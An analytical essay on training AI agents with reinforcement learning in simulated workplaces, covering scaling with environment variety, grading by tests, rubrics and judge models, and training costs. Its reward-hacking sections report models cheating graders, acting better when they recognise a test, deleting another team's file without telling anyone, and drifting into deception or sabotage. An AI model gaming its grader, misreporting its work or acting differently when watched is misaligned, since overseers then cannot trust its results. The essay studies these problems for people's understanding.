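Records in simulated workplaces are often too tidy, and there can be too few of them. A database in Agent World Model contains about 129 records on average, which is very small for a business. CORECRAFT, however, deliberately includes conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and a search tool that returns at most ten results without saying whether there are more. When a search for a product's orders returned ten results, GPT-5.2 reported them as if they were all the orders in November.

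Some evidence suggests that deliberately adding disturbances to a simulation helps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to simulate software and produce disturbances that are rare in real systems. Agents that practised with these disturbances gained 12.3 points on MCPMark, a test of tool use, and 16.3 points on WideSearch, a test of gathering information. They gained far less when they practised without controlled disturbances. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding about irrelevant details.

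People are harder to simulate accurately. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer in τ-bench. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with real people. The simulated customers also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people said when they were dissatisfied. The benchmark's automatic scores were unrelated to how good people thought the service was. Scores from simulated customer service, including some of those above, therefore probably overstate how well a model would do with real customers.

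A model that practises only on cooperative customers gets little experience with someone at Hallam Instruments who answers half a question or gives the wrong order number. One remedy is to train the simulated customer too. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a nine-billion-weight model built for this purpose. Agents that practised with it scored 31.1 when GPT-5.6 played the user in the test, compared with 26.9 for agents that had practised with GPT-5.5. All nine users in the tests were language models, so the results show that the agents adapted better to unfamiliar simulated people but don't show whether they would work better with real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which appeared only in May, describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects a trained assistant's work with people.

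Models trained on copies of websites have had some success on the real ones. *Fara-1.5* (2026) built synthetic copies of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub and recorded attempts at tasks in them. One Qwen model was trained on these recordings, and a second only on a small amount of material from other sites. The first did better on the four live sites. Both models learned by imitation, not RL, but the result shows that a copy can be faithful enough to teach a model something about the original.

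None of these experiments puts a model to work in a real firm. A direct test would compare two copies of the same model doing the same job for the same employer, one trained in simulated workplaces and one not. Mechanize's claim depends on the difference in their performance, which a test in a second simulation can't fully establish.

### Is there a curve like GPT-3's?

To support the founders' analogy with GPT-3, a study would have to train models in more and more environments while keeping the amount of practice constant, and test them on occupations and software absent from training. Success on these tests would have to keep rising through several tenfold increases in the number of environments. Models with more varied training should also need less experience to learn a new job, since GPT-3 was notable for adapting quickly.

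Researchers have published parts of such a curve. Wang and colleagues trained the 4B model in 10, 100 and 526 environments. It did much worse on the held-out tests with 10, probably because it had overfitted. It improved substantially with 100 and further with 526. *Agent-World* (2026) generated 1,978 environments, and models trained with its method did better on three tests of tool use than models trained with earlier methods such as EnvScaler's. This doesn't show how much the number of environments mattered, because the methods differ in other ways, and Agent-World's models imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by another model before RL began.

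*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding environments, because its models improved more when the number rose from 50 to 75 than when it rose from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, since the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to what the analogy requires. They varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts separately, mostly with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion weights. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept the total amount of practice nearly the same. They defined loss as −log(success rate) on held-out tasks and fitted this curve:

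loss = floor + K × D^(−α)

Here D is the quantity they increased, K is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. The last column follows from the formula, since halving the loss above the floor requires multiplying D by 2^(1/α). They also separated new worlds, such as an unfamiliar app or code repository, from changes to the tools and rules within a world.

| What increases | α | Increase needed to halve the loss above the floor |
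|---|---|---|
| Distinct worlds | 0.44 | about 5 times |
| Versions with different tools or rules | 0.28 | about 12 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | about 14 times |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | about 550 times |

He et al. found that adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped more than adding attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tried. When a model had few environments, extra tasks hardly helped. This is good evidence for the founders' emphasis on variety and suggests that a lab would gain more from a new simulated company than from another thousand tasks in an existing one.

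The same curve also suggests that variety alone won't make a model as dependable as an employer needs. If a model succeeds on 20% of unfamiliar tasks and we assume in its favour that the floor is zero, it would need about five times as many worlds to succeed on 45%, 23 times as many to reach 67%, and about 100,000 times as many to reach 99%. This extrapolates far beyond the range in the experiments, and He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents, not their exact values. Larger models may also start from a much higher success rate.

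Synthetic environments may not supply all the variety that training needs. In a study by He and colleagues, they stopped being a good replacement for real environments when there were more than about nine for each real one. For synthetic tasks, the limit was about three for each real task.

Their curve also measures transfer only to new software within the same field. They trained models on some code repositories and tested them on others, and did the same with apps. Nobody has published a similar curve for new occupations, though labs train in many more environments and could have drawn one privately.

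If such a curve were nearly flat, simulated workplaces could still automate many jobs, but developers would have to add occupations one at a time. Xi and colleagues' results suggest that this is feasible. After their 7B model learned the online shop, they trained it in the crafting game, where it did slightly better than a model trained only there. Its score in the shop fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. With this approach, the work of building environments would grow with the number of different jobs, and the sudden jump to general ability that the founders expect would not occur.

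## Whether ordinary work can be graded

Developers who build tasks for a new occupation also need a way to grade them, and much office work has no agreed scoring method. Training with language models as graders produced clear gains on such work in 2026. However, grading programs and language model graders both make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit, and the results of some valuable work arrive too late to train on.

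### From exact tests to results next year

An account administrator's duties range from ones that a program can check within a second to ones whose results take a year to appear:

| How to check the work | Example duty | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test | Change Hallam's billing address | The test misses an error that nobody anticipated |
| Comparison with a reference answer | List all unpaid invoices and their total | The reference is wrong, or another answer is equally good |
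| Written rubric, applied by a judging model | Reply to a customer who is angry about a wrong invoice | The judge misreads the reply, or the rubric leaves something out |
| Expert opinion | Decide whether a late payer should get more time | Experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree |
| Later results | Keep Hallam as a customer | The result comes too late and has many other causes |

One request can need several kinds of checking. CORECRAFT simulates a company that sells computer parts. The purchase date, the return window and the product's condition determine whether a customer may have a refund, so that decision has a right answer, but the message explaining a refusal does not. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. Mehta and colleagues had experts split each task into criteria such as whether the factual claims match the records and whether the reply covers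 everything the customer asked.

It is hard for experts to grade the work directly because RL needs so many scores. The CORECRAFT run covered 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each. An expert who spent ten minutes on every attempt would need about 2,700 hours, or sixteen months of full-time work. With a rubric, the expert writes down the standards once, and a language model uses them to score thousands of attempts.

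Mechanize combines tests and rubrics in its programming tasks. Tests are reliable, but the instructions then have to spell out details that an employer would normally leave open. A model judging by a rubric can accept any good solution, but it may score the same work differently a second time.

### Comparing a games console frame by frame

GBA Eval, in which a model writes an emulator (a program that runs Game Boy Advance games on an ordinary computer), shows how exact grading can be when the work allows it. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) explains that the grading uses both existing test suites and real games. For the games, engineers record a series of button presses, such as those that complete the first few levels. The grader feeds the same presses to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an open-source emulator known for its accuracy, and compares the two pictures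 on every frame. It can also compare the sound. The console shows about 60 frames a second, so ten minutes of play gives about 36,000 picture comparisons.

This works because the console is deterministic, so the same game with the same button presses always produces the same frames. It has no clock or other source of randomness, and even events that look random to a player depend only on the exact timing of the presses. If the two pictures differ, one of the emulators is wrong. Yang and colleagues left out the few games whose cartridges have extra hardware, such as a light sensor.

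Replication training is hard to extend beyond software because it relies on two conditions that few jobs meet. The workplace must respond to the same actions in the same way every time, and the work must have a single correct result. A simulated office can nearly meet the first condition if every attempt starts from the same saved state, although a simulated customer may still answer the same email differently each time. The second condition fails whenever a duty has more than one good outcome. For example, two excellent replies to an angry customer might have no sentences in common.

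Exact grading also doesn't guarantee that a model will check its own work well. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion among Mechanize staff, Stephen Yang says that models writing an emulator can watch how the reference emulator responds to any input, but most only start the games. The better models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes press a button to get past the menu, but none plays the games. As a result, the models' emulators usually start games well but go wrong once play begins.

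Ege Erdil adds that human developers find rare faults by using their software for a long time and reading users' bug reports. Simulated users can't easily replace these reports, because language models tend to try the same superficial things and conclude that the software looks good.

### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

Ordinary programming tasks rarely get such careful graders. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model edits the code to fix each problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

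In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't requested. For instance, one description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three. The flawed problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the full set. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that between 5% and 10% of the full set was flawed.

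GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one problem, its reasoning included a feature from the project's later release notes, which were evidently in its training data. A skilled engineer who hadn't seen those notes would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers judged that tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

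Weak tests give models credit for work an employer would send back. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

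METR doesn't read the result as a limit on what models can do, because the newest model in its study dates from September 2025 and none of the models had the chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. The result is more worrying for training, where a test suite that passes such a change rewards the model as if the work were perfect.

Erdil thinks this has shaped how models write software. If tests depend on details that a model can't know, RL rewards it for guessing what the tests will check and neglecting everything else. He gives the example of a pop-up form that closes and loses what the user typed if they drag the mouse past the edge of the window while selecting text. A typical test opens the form, enters some text and saves it, so it misses the fault.

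### How often models cheat

RL strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, including reward hacking. Suppose a grader for the account administrator's inbox counts only the messages still open. A model could earn full marks by closing every message without answering it.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documented cheating by o3 and other models. Cheating remained common on hard tasks in early 2026. On tasks that take people eight hours or more, at least 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Cheating can therefore distort training and also measures of progress, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

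Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tests models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

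A low rate of cheating in a test may not mean a low rate at work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when it was told that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they suggest that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Monitors also miss some cheating, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts as lower bounds.

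Barber and Denain interviewed people who buy and build environments. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

### What cheating in training does to later behaviour

Models can keep habits they learned from a faulty grader even in environments without that fault. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave programming models hard, unfamiliar problems in an environment designed to block known shortcuts. Nearly every model still searched for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The paper interprets this as a habit the models learned in training environments that leaked answers. It did not test any GPT models.

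Instructions don't reliably undo such habits. In one test described in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and in 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Some effects are merely odd or wasteful. MIRI also recounts how OpenAI trained a model with a grader that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and the habit spread to later models that OpenAI trained on its answers. Erdil describes programming agents that run a ten-minute command, keep only the last ten lines of output, and then have to run it again because the information they needed was earlier in the output. He thinks training taught them to save space in their context but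 did little to teach them to save time.

Reward hacking can also have more serious effects. Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training on harmless forms of reward hacking could lead models to hack in new ways, and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. That year, MacDiarmid and colleagues observed deception and sabotage in models that had learned to reward hack during RL, though only under some conditions. An employer who wants an AI system to do a whole job unsupervised would have to rule out such behavior, which a grader of individual tasks might never detect.

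### Training with rubrics

Rubrics make it possible to train on work that has no single right answer. A typical rubric score is:

score = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a reply about a wrong invoice earns points if it identifies the invoice (3 points), gives the correct amount (5), says when a new invoice will arrive (2) and avoids promising a discount without permission (5). A reply that only misses the arrival date scores 13 out of 15, or 87%. One that includes all three facts but promises a discount scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. If the other attempts average 50%, the group-relative method will reinforce the reply with the unauthorised discount. Designers can prevent this by giving zero to any reply that makes certain mistakes.

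The most informative gains come from Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They trained separate copies of an Nvidia model on five sets of expert-written tasks from Surge AI. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded four of the sets against experts' rubrics or answers. These are some of the results for those four:

| Training tasks | Test | Grader in the test | Before | After |
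|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in a simulated company | AutomationBench | Program | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Requests with many constraints | IFBench | Program | 72.3% | 76.8% |
| Requests with many constraints | MultiChallenge | Judging model | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Questions about professional charts | Chartography | Judging model | 39.4% | 50.6% |
| Questions about business documents | GDP.pdf | Judging model | 10.4% | 24.2% |

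The first two rows matter most because a program grades those tests. A model can't raise its score on them by learning which answers GPT-6.1 Sol rates highly, so at least part of the improvement is real. Surge, which sells this kind of training data, built the last two tests, but other groups built the first three.

The penalties in the rubrics also seem to matter. The copy trained on documents gained 8 points on AutomationBench without any practice with business applications, but the share of tasks in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. That share fell from 37.3% to 32.5% for the copy trained in the simulated company, whose training score had dropped to zero or below whenever it changed something it was supposed to leave alone.

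Even rubrics written by experts can contain mistakes. Auditors of GDP.pdf judged 49 criteria broken and clarified the instructions for another 27. These corrections raised the trained model's score from 24.2% to 31.0%. Rubrics written by language models may be worse. *FinProBench* (2026) cites a study that measured a 27% gap between them and experts' rubrics.

Developers already train this way at scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of simulated environments for professional work, graded by an earlier version of the same model. This makes grading stable, but the grader may share the trained model's blind spots. Rubric training can also work with little data. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small models learned to write research reports from 1,000 to 3,000 examples and did better than earlier models trained on as many as 90,000.

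### How far to trust a judging model

A judge that gives a different verdict on each reading adds noise to training. *RAR^2* (2026), a study from Tencent and three universities, has the judge assess each answer several times. It then asks how much of the variation comes from real differences between answers:

reliability of the average verdict = K × φ ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × φ)

K is the number of verdicts, and φ is the share of variation in a single verdict that reflects real differences. If φ is 0.2, one verdict has a reliability of 0.2, and the average of five has about 0.56. The method drops criteria whose reliability is probably below 0.5. On medical, legal, financial and other professional questions, a model with 30 billion weights trained this way scored 47.5% on average, compared with 43.9% under ordinary rubric training. More than 40% of the signals from medical rubrics had been unstable.

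A judge can be consistent without being accurate. When the researchers made the judge always choose its most likely verdict, it became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Giving more weight to confident verdicts and leaving out attempts on which the judges disagreed worked better than using the best single judge, but averaging the judges' scores didn't.

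Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when a model trains against a weak judge. They compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three leading models. On a scale where 100 means full agreement, those three models scored about 79 to 81 against human experts, which is within the range of agreement between experts.

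When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, the share of newly earned credit that all three leading models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or were only roughly on topic.

A better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. The three leading models compared medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

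This result comes from a small, older model with one training run per setting, so it doesn't show that rubric training always makes work worse. Mehta and Chen's gains on tests graded by programs show that it doesn't have to. But an employer could easily get the same kind of failure, with replies that mention everything in the rubric and still annoy customers.

### Whether progress in mathematics and code will carry over

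In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the mathematics educator, Dwarkesh Patel argues that easy checking is only half of the reason AI had advanced so much faster in mathematics than elsewhere, and that the work must also be repeatable. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but a shop will block a model that tries to place a thousand practice orders. A lab can copy a code repository into hundreds of identical containers, so if one attempt succeeds and another fails, the cause must be something the model did. A business or a day of trading can't be replayed like this.

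Simulated workplaces largely answer the objection about repeatability, since a developer can reset the simulated supplier as often as necessary. They help less with checking whether the work is good. Patel's most extreme example of work that is hard to check is group theory, which grew out of Évariste Galois's work in the early nineteenth century. The academy of his day rejected his papers, and other mathematicians took about a hundred years to agree on the value of his ideas, so any score available at the time would have discouraged the work.

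Good writing is a less extreme case. Sanderson thinks models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but not a good student essay from one that people would choose to read. Patel adds that models overrate essays with all the outward signs of quality. The medical answers Mahmoud and colleagues describe, which were long and complete but less accurate, fit this description.

Mehta and Chen's results, along with other evidence, make it hard to maintain that RL works only where a program can check the answer. Patel notes that programming agents have become better at writing clean code, which ordinary tests don't measure, and he suspects that labs use judging models to teach this. DeepSeek trained a model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, with a second model to check the first one's judgments. Patel also admits that he often prefers a language model's explanation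 to the text it explains. Silver and Sutton's objection to expert opinion, that a model can learn only what its judge appreciates, is more defensible, but that limit will move as judges improve.

Results that appear months later are the hardest to bring within that limit. A simulation can skip ahead a year and generate a result for whether Hallam renewed its contract, but its designers, or a language model playing Hallam, would have to decide what makes the customer stay. A model trained on that result would learn those assumptions, which may be wrong. The supplier could train a better judge on its own records of customers who stayed and left. But those records show only what followed the decisions Rosa and her colleagues made, so they can't show whether Hallam would have stayed if refused the extra month to pay.

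## What training on long and realistic work costs

Even with a good grader, a lab has to pay for every attempt. For a programming task of up to a few hours, the computing costs between about $10 and a few thousand dollars, and building the task costs a few hundred dollars or more. Leading labs can afford many tasks at these prices. Month-long tasks are harder to train on because each attempt uses far more computing, takes days to finish and may still produce only one grade.

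### Computing for one task

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that a single task would soon use $2,400 of computing over its lifetime. They started from the list price of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was $15 per million tokens of output. They treated this as the true cost, because a lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell that output. Attempts at the hardest training tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens. Lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so the founders expected 500,000 tokens within a year:

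500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the task's lifetime

The five runs include research experiments as well as the training of finished models. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different totals:

| Assumption | Lifetime computing cost |
|---|---|
| The founders' figures | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt, as in August 2025 | $480 |
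| 2.5 million tokens per attempt, after another year of fivefold growth | $12,000 |
| $5 per million tokens | $800 |
| $50 per million tokens | $8,000 |
| 16 attempts per run | $600 |
| One run | $480 |

The $50 price is realistic for an expensive model. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) shows list prices as high as $30 and $50 per million output tokens in July 2026.

In his Redwood Research essay on environments, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a cost of $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. The founders' 320 attempts (64 × 5) fall within his range for attempts, so the estimates differ in the cost of each one. At $15 per million tokens, Greenblatt's upper figure of $1 per attempt buys about 67,000 tokens, while the founders expected an attempt to use 500,000.

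When a reader pointed this out, Greenblatt gave two reasons for his lower figure. Labs also train on many smaller tasks, in which the model writes much less, and list prices could easily be three times what the computing costs the lab. A threefold markup alone would reduce the founders' figure to $800, which is within his range. The two sides therefore roughly agree about the hardest programming tasks and disagree mainly about the average one. The list price is the right measure only if the lab is short of chips and turning customers away, because training then takes the place of sales at that price.

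### Building and buying tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though especially complex programming tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Environments cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. If each copy supports 200 tasks, the simple one adds $100 to the cost of each task and the complex one adds $1,500. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, these would cost several million dollars, but labs can reuse them for later models.

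In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Greenblatt agreed with the direction but thought they had overstated average spending by a factor of ten or more. The interviews, published in early 2026, support a figure in between but closer to Greenblatt's view, since the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is about $630. Mechanize's own tasks probably cost thousands of dollars, since each takes about a week to build, and a week of an engineer's time costs about $4,000 at a salary of $200,000 a year. The prediction therefore holds for the most demanding tasks but was too high for typical ones, at least in early 2026. Later public figures cover only total spending.

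Those totals have risen quickly. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the data company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of AI models. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to the experts it hires, so its customers are paying mostly for skilled labour. The revenue comes from environments, other expert data and model evaluation. Mercor expanded its environments business in July by buying the startup Deeptune. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but gives no separate figure for environments.

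Estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Wing VC, a venture capital firm, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that the company spent tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures are small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing, which Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

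A billion dollars would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each. Using all of them, at $2,400 of computing per task, would cost another $2.4 billion, about 6% of Anthropic's yearly computing bill. So money is not the main obstacle to training on tasks that take hours. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the bottleneck. They found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and check their work.

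### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord thinks training on long tasks is inefficient in a less visible way, because the model gets little feedback for each token it writes. During pretraining, a model predicts each token, sees the correct one and can learn from the difference. During RL with a pass-or-fail grader, it may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded.

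Ord measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimates that a token offers at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. For a task that the model passes with probability p, a grade offers:

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

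This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.14 bits at 2% and 0.08 bits at 99%. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so longer attempts spread the same bit over more tokens:

| Length of attempt | Most information from the grade | Pretraining on as many tokens, at 3 bits each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 bit | 3,000 bits | 3,000 |
| 500,000 tokens | 1 bit | 1.5 million bits | 1.5 million |

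Each bit of information from a 500,000-token attempt costs at least $7.50 at the founders' prices. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model would learn very slowly if it got only a single bit from each month-long project.

Ord warns that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. An account administrator needs to know whether an invoice was right, but not the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A model may also need few bits if it already has the necessary skills. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 known approaches takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000).

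Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that RL works partly by selecting among strategies a model already has. They compared 16 answers per question from a Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16. If an AI account administrator already knows how to compare an invoice with a purchase order, RL only has to make it do so regularly. Ord's argument is more worrying for skills the model doesn't have yet.

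Partial credit also helps. A grader that checks 27 points, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, could provide up to 27 bits, which would lower the ratio for a 500,000-token attempt from 1.5 million to about 56,000. But the checks overlap in practice, because a model that opens the wrong contract will fail many of them at once. Ord doubts that a model can get more than a few useful bits from even a very detailed score.

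Ord suggests that RL has nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining provided breadth. He expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4. If he is right, the founders' "GPT-3 moment" is unlikely however much labs spend. The transfer experiments give mixed evidence. Xi and colleagues found little transfer between environments, as Ord would expect, but the model trained in CORECRAFT improved at unrelated office tasks.

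### Where the curves flatten

Scaling studies measure what extra computing buys in practice. The largest public one is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), mostly on mathematics. They found that scores on held-out problems follow an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

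C is the computing used so far, M is the amount needed for the model to make half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for their best method in one comparison. At that value, a model makes 80% of its possible gain by 2M, 94% by 4M and 99% by 10M. After that, more computing adds almost nothing unless something else changes.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, using a model with 8 billion weights, and closely forecast the second half. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the curve's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing the model 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL computing. Better pretraining and longer attempts therefore both make RL more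 productive, although longer attempts cost more.

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 updates of two training runs, then continued the runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the computing. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run that added programming flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. A lab that trains on office work may therefore find it harder to predict what further spending will achieve than one that trains on mathematics.

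The S-curve is also flat at the beginning, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out. Under the formula above, the gain from a given percentage increase in computing is proportional to

(score − start) × (ceiling − score)

Suppose a model starts at 10% and has a ceiling of 60%. The product of the points it has gained and the points it has left to gain is 625 when it scores 35%, but only 49 at 11% and 96 at 58%. Progress is slowest when success has only just begun to rise, which is where a model would be on tasks far longer than it can manage.

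Ord drew a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning model o1, estimating that RL training needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from using 100 times more computing to run the finished model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the computing axis. It adds that Khatri and colleagues' method improves more than twice as steeply as the group-relative method on comparable tests.

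Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath test in April 2025, but GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. Training on tasks of a fixed difficulty should therefore become much cheaper, but labs might not spend less, because they can use the savings to train on longer tasks.

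### A month of work, 64 times

Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half. If token use grows in proportion to task length, a task that takes a person a working month (167 hours) would take the model about 111 million tokens. The table applies the founders' prices to that figure, and to a tenth of it in case newer models need fewer tokens. It also assumes that the model writes 100 tokens a second.

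| | Founders' task | Month-long task | Month-long task with a tenth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 500,000 | 111 million | 11 million |
| Cost per attempt | $7.50 | $1,670 | $167 |
| Cost of 64 attempts | $480 | $107,000 | $10,700 |
| Cost over five runs | $2,400 | $533,000 | $53,000 |
| Writing time | 1.4 hours | 13 days | 31 hours |

The 64 attempts can run at the same time, but the updates have to happen one after another, because the model has to try again after each change to its weights. If every update waited for a full set of attempts, 200 updates would take about seven years at 13 days each, or eight and a half months at 31 hours each. A simulated workplace can skip the three weeks before Hallam's rejected invoice comes back, but not the time the model spends writing or waiting for programs to run.

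Long tasks also reduce the number of independent attempts a lab can make with the same amount of computing. One month-long attempt uses as many tokens as 222 attempts at the founders' task. A lab would get at most 64 bits from pass-or-fail grades on 64 month-long attempts, compared with about 14,000 if it used the same amount of computing on the shorter task.

If the founders' 10,000 years of practice, counted round the clock, consisted entirely of month-long tasks, there would be about 525,000 tasks (10,000 × 8,760 hours ÷ 167 hours each). One training run on all of them would cost about $56 billion, or $5.6 billion with a tenth of the tokens. The higher figure is more than Anthropic currently spends on all its computing in a year. But it is only about 0.3% of the $18 trillion in yearly American wages that the founders describe as their market, so investors might still pay it if they were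 confident the method would work.

### How labs can avoid paying the full price

Labs have already shortened the wait for slow attempts. Kourabi and Patel describe in-flight updates, which give the model new weights while its slowest attempts are still running and can double the number of updates in a given time. These updates don't reduce the tokens per attempt, and by the end of a 13-day attempt, its early part would have come from a much older version of the model.

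Developers can save more by training on parts of the work. If they divide a month's work into 100 parts, each with its own starting state and grader, each attempt takes about three hours, and grading the whole month can yield up to 100 bits of information instead of one. But someone has to write the graders, and grading the parts separately can miss mistakes that matter only later. For example, an administrator might record the wrong address in week one and still pass that part, because the invoice wouldn't come back until week four.

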